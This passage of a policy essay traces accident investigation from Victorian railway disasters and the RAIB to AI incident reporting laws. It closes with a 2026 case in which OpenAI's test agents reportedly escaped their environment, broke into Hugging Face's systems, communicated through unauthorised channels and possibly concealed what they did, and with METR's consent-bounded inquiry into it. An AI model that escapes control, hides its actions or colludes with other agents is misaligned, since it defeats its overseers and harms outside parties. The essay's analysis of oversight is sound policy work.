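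Shiels considers the inquiry procedurally unfair for this reason. He also notes that the Board invited the Scottish authorities to prosecute Bouch, but that the Lord Advocate refused because he thought Bouch had acted in good faith on the defective science of the time. A trial would also have been difficult because Yolland would have had to give evidence.

Joseph Chamberlain, president of the Board, defended Hutchinson. He argued that an inspection did not guarantee an engineer's design, and that requiring a department to approve designs would hold back enterprise and replace the engineer's real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office".

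Chamberlain was right that three or four inspectors could not recalculate every large bridge in the country, and that an engineer with government approval would have had someone else to blame. But his description did not match what had happened with Bouch's bridge. Bouch had asked a public office for its view before he designed it, and another officer of the same department had approved its opening. The Board had influenced both the design and the opening without accepting responsibility for either. Bouch's own responsibility had not made him cautious enough either. He told the inquiry that allowing for strong winds would have cost more.

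The Board became more active in some ways. After Yolland and Barlow recommended rules on wind pressure for railway structures, it appointed both to a commission on the subject. It also got permission to send lawyers and witnesses to a parliamentary committee on the Tay Bridge, according to Hansard. Hansard also records that in February 1881 a member asked about the Solway bridge, which, like the Tay Bridge, had passed a government inspection before floating ice damaged it. But Chamberlain still rejected regular state surveys of bridges and rolling stock. According to Hansard, he said in December 1882 that they would require "an army of officials" and increase danger by reducing the companies' responsibility.

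The Tay Bridge is therefore better evidence against government approval of unusual designs than against compulsory signals and brakes. An inspector could enforce the block system just by checking that a company was using a method that other companies had used for years, but he could not have judged Bouch's bridge without knowing more about wind than most engineers did.

### Armagh, 12 June 1889

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion left Armagh for the seaside at Warrenpoint. The driver thought the train was too heavy, and it stalled near the top of a climb of just over three miles. The crew decided to divide it, take the front part over the summit and come back for the rest.

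The official report, reprinted by the family-history site Sinton Family Trees, describes a train of 15 vehicles "fitted throughout with the non-automatic vacuum brake". Every carriage therefore had a brake, but those on the rear carriages stopped working when the crew uncoupled them from the engine. Only a handbrake then held the rear carriages on the slope, and nobody seems to have applied it fully. When the front part of the train nudged them, they began to roll back towards Armagh with the passengers locked inside.

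The line did not use the block system, so the next train had already left Armagh and was climbing towards the carriages when they ran into it. The essay on signalling gives the toll as 78 dead, including 42 children and teenagers, and 262 injured. ORR gives 80 dead and 260 injured.

Inspectors had recommended remedies for both failures for years. According to Hansard, a member reminded the Commons six days after the crash that the Board had told companies twelve years earlier that there was no reason for further delay over brakes. He said inspectors had since recommended automatic brakes in their reports on many hundreds of accidents, yet 40 per cent of vehicles on some lines still had no continuous brakes. Hansard also records that in July another member asked whether the Great Northern of Ireland, which ran the excursion, used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles, and whether it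 had any engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements.

The government began planning a new law before it had the inspector's report. On 21 June the minister declined to discuss the causes while that report and legal proceedings were pending, but according to Hansard, he said that any bill would probably deal with more than automatic brakes. He could decide this so early because the inspectors had made the technical case long before Armagh.

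### The Act of 30 August 1889

The government revived the 1873 bill and added a provision on brakes. Under the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, the Board could order a company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and fit automatic continuous brakes to its passenger trains within a fixed time. Interlocking would not have helped at Armagh, but the inspectors had been recommending it for almost thirty years.

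The Act answered several of the objections from the 1870s. The Board had to consider the amount and type of traffic, hear the company first and allow exceptions where it saw fit, so it did not have to impose the same equipment on a line with three trains a day as on a busy one. The Act described what a brake had to do without naming a make, so the Board could avoid choosing between rival inventors. The Board had recommended almost the same conditions in a circular of 1877, and Parliament had used them for the returns of 1878, which companies had to complete. The Board could now enforce them.

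To help with the cost, the Act let companies borrow the sum the Board certified, at up to 5 per cent interest, by issuing debentures that ranked equally with or ahead of their existing ones. If a company disobeyed an order, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission, a specialist court, to enforce it. The Act also required companies to report excessive working hours among staff responsible for safety, but it did not limit those hours.

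Inspectors could still only investigate and advise, and the Board decided whether to issue an order. The companies kept operational control of their trains. But The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* rightly calls the Act a watershed for an industry that had until then argued successfully to regulate itself.

### What persuasion achieved and what delay cost

By 1889, largely through persuasion, companies had already interlocked nine-tenths of their connections and installed the block system on most double lines. The Board's control over new works also helped, as did the prospect of compensation claims and the usefulness of better signals for handling traffic. But persuasion did least for passengers of the most reluctant companies, whose lines could still lack these safeguards despite the high national average.

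Any estimate of how many lives an earlier law would have saved is rough. Bury counted 155 deaths for 1872 to 1875, or about 39 a year. The Earl of Aberdeen said in 1873 that the block system and interlocking might have prevented nearly half of recent accidents. If those accidents caused a similar share of the deaths, up to about 19 passengers a year died for lack of this equipment, besides railway workers. Buckhurst's bill would not have saved most of these people, because existing lines would have had until 1878 to comply, and by then many companies had acted without being forced.

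The later delay is harder to excuse. Buckhurst's bill would have required the block system on the line out of Armagh more than eleven years before the disaster. With the block system in use, the second train would probably have been waiting at the station, though the runaway carriages might still have crashed at the bottom of the hill. An automatic brake would have been more reliable, because it would have held the rear carriages as soon as the crew disconnected them. The Board had described such a brake in 1877, and at least one company had adopted it by the end of 1878, so a law passed then with a five-year deadline could have prevented the deaths at Armagh.

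Companies kept taking advice even after they had legal duties. In November 1890 a signalman at Norton Fitzwarren forgot a waiting train and let another run into it. Colonel Rich had heard that many signalmen jammed a flag stick into a lever to remind themselves that a train was standing on the line. He suggested that companies supply a proper device marked "Train waiting", and many did, although the 1889 Act did not let the Board order it.

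## 1990 to 2026: why investigators were separated from regulators

For more than a century after the Act of 1889, the Railway Inspectorate approved new works, advised the railways and investigated accidents. An inspector might therefore have to find out whether a colleague's approval had contributed to a crash. Britain ended this arrangement in October 2005, when the new Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) took over the investigations, while approval and enforcement stayed with the regulator. The RAIB has much stronger powers to collect evidence than the Victorian inspectors had, but it still cannot order anyone to follow its advice.

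### An office that might investigate itself

The conflict began with the inspectors' power to postpone openings. In 1849 an inspector, Lintorn Simmons, refused to accept a viaduct over the River Trent at Torksey because he was unhappy with its novel tubular girders. Leading engineers thought he was clearly wrong, and the inspectors approved the bridge without changes under threat of a parliamentary inquiry. If it had later fallen, the same few officers would have had to judge their own decision, much as Yolland did when he investigated the Tay Bridge after advising its engineer on wind.

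In December 1990 the government moved the Inspectorate from the Department of Transport to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety. The officials who asked railway staff what had gone wrong now worked for a body that could prosecute the staff's employer. After the most prominent crashes, a judge often held a public inquiry, but these inquiries tended to become contests over who was guilty, and some had to wait for criminal trials to finish.

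The move did not separate approval from investigation. Critics pointed out that if the HSE had approved a track layout or signalling scheme that later seemed to be at fault, it would be investigating itself.

### Ladbroke Grove and Lord Cullen

On 5 October 1999 two trains collided head-on at high speed at Ladbroke Grove Junction, about two miles west of London's Paddington station. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*.

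The HSE investigated the immediate causes. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE, appointed the judge Lord Cullen to hold a public inquiry. His terms of reference required him to take account of the HSE's findings and to consider whether the system of regulation was appropriate. He therefore had to rely partly on the regulator's account of the crash while judging the system that the regulator ran.

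Cullen's second report (2001) made 74 recommendations, 17 of them about accident investigation. He wanted an independent investigating branch, like those that already existed for aircraft and ships. He also recommended a separate body to set industry standards and wanted safety regulation to remain independent. In the RAIB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the chief inspector, Andrew Hall, describes the result as three independent parties "with a little bit of inbuilt conflict". The companies run the railway, the RAIB investigates, and the ORR regulates. The ORR's predecessor took over the Railway Inspectorate in 2006.

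### What the RAIB can investigate and demand

The *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003* requires the RAIB to investigate every serious railway accident. *The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005* define a serious accident as a derailment or collision with an obvious impact on how the railway regulates or manages safety. The definition includes any derailment or collision that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or causes at least €2 million of damage. The RAIB can also investigate near misses.

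Companies must report some events immediately, others within three working days and the rest in a monthly list. Failure to report is an offence. In 2025 the RAIB received 488 notifications, made preliminary examinations of 54 events and opened full investigations into 16 of them. The ten full reports it published that year took an average of 11.7 months, but the RAIB can issue urgent advice much sooner. After a train hit a landslip at Shap in November 2025, it warned in December that lineside monitoring equipment might fail to detect some collapsing slopes.

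Nobody may enter the site of one of the most serious accidents, or move anything there, without an inspector's consent. The exceptions cover rescue, urgent safety work and people with their own legal powers, such as the police. Railway companies and their equipment suppliers must preserve relevant evidence, including electronic records held far from the site. Inspectors can enter railway property and nearby land, take away objects and require people to answer questions or hand over records. A person who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly misleads an inspector, risks up to 51 weeks in prison.

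The police and the ORR may investigate the same crash for their own purposes. If their plans conflict with the RAIB's, the chief inspector can decide whether a proposed step should go ahead. An inspector may destroy a component to test it, but must first notify any other investigator entitled to examine it and let them attend. These rules limit disputes over wreckage between separate investigators.

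### Causes without blame

The Act forbids the RAIB to consider or determine blame or liability, but the RAIB can still report a cause from which readers will infer blame. At Norwood Junction in south London, for example, a train left with a wheelchair ramp still attached, and people on the platform had to dodge it. Nobody was hurt. The RAIB found that one cause was the driver's use of a mobile phone. It did not have to decide whether the driver had committed an offence, but it could not sensibly have left the phone out of its report.

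Witnesses have more protection than they had under the 1871 Act, which compelled them to answer but gave them no protection in return. Under the government's plan, described in the explanatory notes, a statement to the RAIB would reach a prosecutor or other outsider only if the witness released it or a court ordered disclosure in the public interest. The 2005 Regulations accordingly prohibit the disclosure of certain evidence without a court order. Witnesses do not get immunity, however, and the plan allowed prosecutors to learn who had given statements so that the police could interview the same people themselves.

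An injured passenger may want to use the published report in court. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a claim over a passenger's death in a vintage biplane, the English Court of Appeal allowed the air accident investigators' report as evidence and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. Courts would probably treat a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) similarly, since Parliament modelled the RAIB on the air investigators.

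American law is stricter. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the United States Code bars any part of its accident reports from evidence in a civil claim for damages over a matter in the report. The NTSB's rules apply this bar only to reports containing the Board's conclusions, such as its finding of probable cause. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, such as those on the wreckage, the weather or the maintenance history. Investigators can also testify about facts they established, usually in a deposition rather than at trial, but not about the Board's conclusions.

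The American rule makes it easier for the Board to write frankly, because its conclusions cannot decide a lawsuit. But a victim's family that has read the official explanation must hire experts to prove it again. The English approach is cheaper for the family but gives companies more reason to argue over the wording of a report.

### Who has to answer

The RAIB addresses most recommendations to the ORR, which passes them to whoever can carry them out. Recipients must reply within three months, saying what they plan to do or why they will do nothing, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). The ORR then has up to twelve months to tell the RAIB what will happen. A company that withholds the details the ORR requires commits an offence. The law therefore requires recipients to answer a recommendation but not to agree with it, much as the signalling returns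 of 1873 required an answer but not agreement.

Closing an investigator's recommendations can take years. After the derailment at Carmont in Scotland in August 2020, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) sent 20 recommendations to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), in March 2022. A year later, Stewart (2023), writing for the ORR, reported that two were closed and 18 open. Four were still open at the end of 2025, according to the RAIB's status list, published in June 2026.

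The table shows the status at the end of 2025 of all 219 recommendations the RAIB had made in the previous five years. The numbers are calculated from the RAIB's percentages.

| Status | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The recipient considered the advice and either acted or justified not acting | 123 | 56.2% |
| Open | Work continues | 65 | 29.7% |
| Awaiting response | The ORR has not yet received a reply | 29 | 13.2% |
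| Insufficient response | The reply does not deal with the problem or justify inaction | 2 | 0.9% |

A closed recommendation may have changed very little. After two trains collided at Salisbury in October 2021, the RAIB asked Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, to review a decision about equipment that automatically brakes trains approaching a red signal. Network Rail had adopted a better design standard but had not applied it to existing signals. It concluded that upgrading them all was not reasonably practicable and decided to do the work when a suitable opportunity arose. The ORR examined the costs and benefits and closed the recommendation. The RAIB lists it as implemented but says in the annual report that it is still concerned about the underlying risk.

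The same caution applies to the inquiries that followed Ladbroke Grove, which made 28 recommendations on train protection. The ORR considers all of them closed or addressed, but Hall wrote in June 2026 that fitting automatic train protection throughout the country was still "a very long way off".

### The dispute over 117 recommendations

On 28 April 2026 Lord Pack asked in the House of Lords what the government was doing about the backlog. Baroness Blake replied for the government that 117 of more than 1,800 recommendations were outstanding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 28th April 2026* (2026), which reproduces Hansard. That is about 6.5 per cent, or 6.2 per cent of the 1,892 recommendations in the RAIB's own count. This low figure is a poor measure of how quickly organisations respond, because it covers twenty years of recommendations, most of which they dealt with long ago.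 Nearly 44 per cent of the recommendations from 2021 to 2025 had not been closed.

Pack complained that nobody would accept responsibility for the list. The Department for Transport had told him that the ORR had to ensure action, but the ORR had denied responsibility for part of it. Blake said that monitoring was the job of the RAIB and the ORR, and offered to look into the discrepancy. When Lord Moylan asked her to say clearly who had to clear the backlog, she defended the process but did not name anyone.

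The explanation is probably that the 2005 Regulations let the RAIB address recommendations to public bodies other than the ORR, and those bodies answer the RAIB directly. The oldest open recommendations on the RAIB's list concern two accidents in 2011. Two are addressed to the HSE and two to the Department for Transport. Another open recommendation, from a death at Eden Park station in 2020, is addressed to the ORR. Blake told the Lords that the department was responsible for five open recommendations, which answers Moylan's question for at least those five.

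Some delay is reasonable. Blake said the department had to avoid unintended consequences, and Lord Tunnicliffe warned that carrying out every recommendation could become "infinitely expensive". But when a public body receives advice directly from the RAIB, with no regulator in between, the same body can also be responsible for reporting whether it has done enough.

### The NTSB and the Washington collision

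The NTSB cannot order changes either. On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB made 50 recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). In September 2026 it rated 11 of 33 responses from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as unacceptable.

According to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, the label "unacceptable" can mean that the FAA disagreed, proposed an inadequate alternative or acted too slowly. The main dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft and can warn a crew of a collision. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before.

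The FAA's administrator had said in July that the agency could act on the equipment without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. Congress had not settled the matter. The Senate had unanimously passed one safety bill, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, which then passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10. The FAA still had not indicated whether it would write a rule.

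The American failure rate of one in three and the British rate of under 1 per cent measure different things. The NTSB grades the responses to its own recommendations, whereas the RAIB's figures mostly record the ORR's opinion of the responses. The American figure also covers a regulator's response to a single disaster, for which the NTSB had partly blamed that regulator.

### What separation gains and loses

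The Washington investigation shows the main benefit of separation. According to Shepardson, the NTSB attributed the collision to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without adequate safeguards, and to its failure to act on earlier recommendations to move them. FAA officials would have found it much harder to publish that conclusion about their own agency.

Hall credits Britain's three-part structure with a "huge safety benefit" and notes that the railway has become safer by almost every significant measure since 2005. He is judging a system he helped to run, but he does not attribute all of the improvement to the RAIB. Better equipment and the removal of many track workers from open lines must also have helped.

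The RAIB is independent of the regulator but not of the government. It is part of the Department for Transport, which appoints its inspectors and receives some of its recommendations. As passenger operators move into public ownership, more of its investigations will concern state-owned organisations. Like many other government bodies, the RAIB has also had to cut its headcount by 8 per cent. In 2003 the government forecast that the RAIB would cost £1.85 million a year, but it spent about £6.1 million in 2024–25. A country that copies the model should therefore expect it to cost more than the first estimate.

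The largest loss from separating investigators from regulators is the direct leverage that Victorian inspectors had over companies waiting to open new works. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch cannot withhold approval, so it must persuade the Office of Rail and Road, which has its own priorities and decides separately whether to use its powers.

Speeding at junctions is a current example. In April 2022 a train nearly overturned at Spital Junction, near Peterborough, after its driver misunderstood the signals and took a low-speed diverging route much too fast. An almost identical incident happened there in 2023, and similar ones followed at other junctions in 2024 and 2025. The RAIB made recommendations and then wrote to the ORR about the continuing danger.

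In the ORR's *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025 to 2026, Hines acknowledges that speeding is one of the railway's least controlled risks and calls progress on it "too slow", although the causes are well understood. The ORR already inspects, approves and enforces, so giving its powers to the investigators would not necessarily have made the railway act sooner.

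## 2020 to mid-2026: AI incident databases and the first reporting laws

In 2020 no organisation had the powers over AI in general that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch has over railways, so the first organised attempt to learn from AI failures relied on press reports. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have since passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents to a government office. These laws should give officials earlier warning of danger, but they mostly leave developers to investigate their own failures.

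### A database of press reports

The AI Incident Database began as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and non-profit groups. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the industry had no shared record of them. The database held more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, grouped by incident. Eighteen, for example, concerned the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. Volunteers could submit a link to any public report.

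McGregor imagined a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation. Searching the database for "translate" would bring up a case in which software turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them" and the user was arrested. The officer could then make sure the feature clearly labelled its output as machine translation. Such a search is useful, but a press article could seldom explain why the software had made the mistake, because the journalist had no access to the company's records.

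McGregor took aviation as a model, but aviation databases contain flight data and the findings of expert investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI databases have no such investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. If a company notices a failure and quietly fixes it, the failure never appears, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how often AI systems go wrong.

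### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to the Californian law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The official text of the reporting rules, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives a start date of 1 January 2027, so New York did not yet require reporting in mid-2026.

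The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice explains how their providers can comply.

The table compares these rules with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU, models with systemic risk |
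|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | A "serious incident", defined more broadly |
| Who is told, and how fast? | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay |
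| Who investigates? | The developer; the state reviews its report | The developer; the state reviews its report | The provider; the Commission may follow up |
| What evidence can officials compel? | The Act adds no power to demand any | The reporting rules add none, but the office can require more information by regulation | Documents, and access to evaluate the model |
| What is published? | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
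| Who checks the repair? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though the Commission can intervene |

The American laws define incidents narrowly. Developers must report theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) if it leads to death or injury, and any loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring must be reported only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

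Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into a hospital's computers and permanently deletes records. Replacing them costs $20 million, but nobody is hurt. The developer would probably have nothing to report in California, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The EU definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The hospital incident would probably qualify as serious harm to property, even if it didn't count as disruption of critical infrastructure.

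Whether the laws apply to a model also depends on how much computation went into training it. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a developer can stay below such thresholds by having a model compute more when it answers, for example by trying a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. California encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year.

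Both American laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

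### The delayed European rules

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in education or the administration of justice. The EU postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. In draft guidance on this duty, the European Commission (2025) said one purpose was to let authorities take corrective measures in time.

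Once the rules apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system will have to tell the system's provider about a serious incident before telling the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends telling both at once. That seems sensible, because a provider who hears first could change the system before any official has seen it.

Reports about high-risk systems will go to national authorities, and reports about general-purpose models will go to the AI Office. Nobody has a duty to combine or publish them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). A fault in one model could therefore cause incidents in several products without any official seeing all the reports.

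A company may also have to report one event under several laws. If an AI agent leaks a bank's customer data, for example, the rules on data protection, cybersecurity and financial firms' computer systems may all apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a proposal to create a single entry point for reports under all three sets of rules.

Most other countries require much less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that required or recommended some form of serious incident reporting, and 78 places where a search for a provision confirmed there was none. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions on AI governance, but only two on reporting.

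### The developer as investigator

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not cover the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so the state could receive a timely and truthful report of every incident without learning what caused any of them.

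The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but SB 53 does not let it enter a developer's premises, question an engineer or demand the logs of what a model did. The office has less access than a railway inspector had in 1840. An outside investigator needs the developer's consent, as in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report and could probably obtain records during the case, but the court would decide whether the company had broken the law rather than what had gone wrong with the model.

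Employees are another possible source of information about incidents. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These rules could expose an incident that managers wanted to hide, but only if an employee knows about it and is willing to take the risk of reporting it. The RAISE Act has no similar protection.

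California does have some influence over repairs. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks the plan. But the developer writes the plan. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final Act does not require these audits.

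New York's law leaves more room for improvement because its office can write regulations requiring further information after an incident. Large developers must also pay the office's running costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), which describes both provisions. If the office required developers to explain the cause of an incident, it would learn much more than the Act guarantees, though it would still depend on their account.

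The EU comes closest to requiring an explanation. A draft of its code of practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, committed signatories to report the chain of events and "a root cause analysis". The company would write this analysis itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and so can check such work, but it does not have to investigate any particular incident or publish any cause it finds.

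### Which events to report

Research on better reporting systems draws mainly on older industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices:

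- whether its goal is to learn or to hold somebody accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- whether it covers only actual harm or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who can know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

They recommend making it possible to report near misses, because these are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and about four-fifths caused none. SB 53's reporting requirement covers almost none of the equivalent AI events.

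There is a reasonable case for keeping the reporting duty narrow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that a wider duty would create more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. It also describes the opposing view that harms which look trivial individually can be serious in total. Wei and Heim suggest a workable compromise in which reporting is compulsory for severe harm and voluntary for everything else.

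Data breach laws also show why vague definitions are dangerous. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting requirements, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. SB 53 may have a similar weakness, since the developer must judge for itself whether a model's deception "materially increased" a catastrophic risk.

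Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a clearer test. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident. For example, the developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. If a non-expert then used the model to plan an attack on an electricity substation, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours, even if the attack failed.

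This would catch near misses without flooding officials with minor complaints. Its main weakness, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer could reduce its reporting duty by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the government review each document to make sure it includes the important claims.

### Whether a report can be used against the reporter

Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to help an industry learn and to punish those responsible, because people who fear punishment are less likely to report. In a survey they cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more willing to report an incident if the report could not be demanded in a lawsuit.

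Their best example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that even a compulsory system can protect the people who report to it, and suggests something similar for the AI Act.

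NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Protection from punishment was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting schemes, are also almost absent from the AI industry.

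Chatzipanagiotis, whose work Ansari summarises, argues for separating incident reporting from liability and for having independent investigators. The medical survey supports separating reporting from liability, though what doctors say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did. The case for independent investigators rests mainly on aviation, where better aircraft and training also improved safety.

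The American AI laws offer only part of this protection. Both exempt incident reports from public records requests, but neither bars their use in lawsuits, whereas the 1842 Act barred such use of the railway companies' accident returns. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over a breach of its rules, but it leaves their other legal rights unchanged. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible in its reports, and California's short form makes this easy.

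Some methods of protecting privacy would also make reports less useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with fairly broad categories. Under this system, the Howden accident of 1840 might have been recorded as "insecure load", with no mention of the half-inch rope that the casting had cut through. Categories are good for counting incidents, but investigators need the details to prevent similar ones.

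### Who should investigate

Ortega proposes giving one government agency the power to obtain a developer's documents, test the model involved and examine some of its internal workings. After finding the cause of an incident, the agency could require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. This would fill the main gap in the American laws, because the agency, rather than the developer, would establish the cause and make sure the problem was fixed.

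Ortega's evidence for the proposal is an analogy with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the American regulator stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant. This shows that a regulator can act on what it learns, but Ortega does not measure how much safer such powers made these industries. Aviation is an imperfect match for the proposal because its accident investigators do not make the rules. Ortega's agency would do both jobs, so it might have to investigate its own decisions.

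AI agents make incidents harder to investigate because several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. None of these laws would require a report of such a small loss, but a similar failure could be serious in a hospital or a bank. The cause might lie in the model, in the software connecting it to other tools, or in how the customer's staff used it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act divides duties among these parties as if their roles were clear, although each may lack information that the others hold. An investigator who could question only the model's developer might therefore miss the cause.

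## July to December 2026: an investigation by invitation and the proposals that followed

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The United States had no accident investigator with the power to enter OpenAI's offices, question its staff or copy its records. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and invited three outside researchers to examine part of it. They published far more than the reporting laws then in force would have made public, but OpenAI had set the limits of their inquiry. By December the White House, members of Congress and the European Commission were all looking for ways to examine developers without relying so heavily on their consent.

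### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

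METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth.

The extra visits improved the findings a good deal. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Each recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage in a project was the name of an agent. If they had left after two days, they might well have published that mistake.

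OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Within it, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of these.

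OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised ways to communicate during training since May, and that they had continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement did not allow the investigators to examine either problem, or to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. A railway inspector with similar terms could have studied how a train's crew behaved before a collision, but not why the signals had failed to stop the train.

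OpenAI allowed METR to describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but could redact any other information that was not already public. METR says it marked every redaction that was important to its conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used, which another developer would want to know to avoid the same behaviour. OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The investigators also changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

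### Limits the investigators reported

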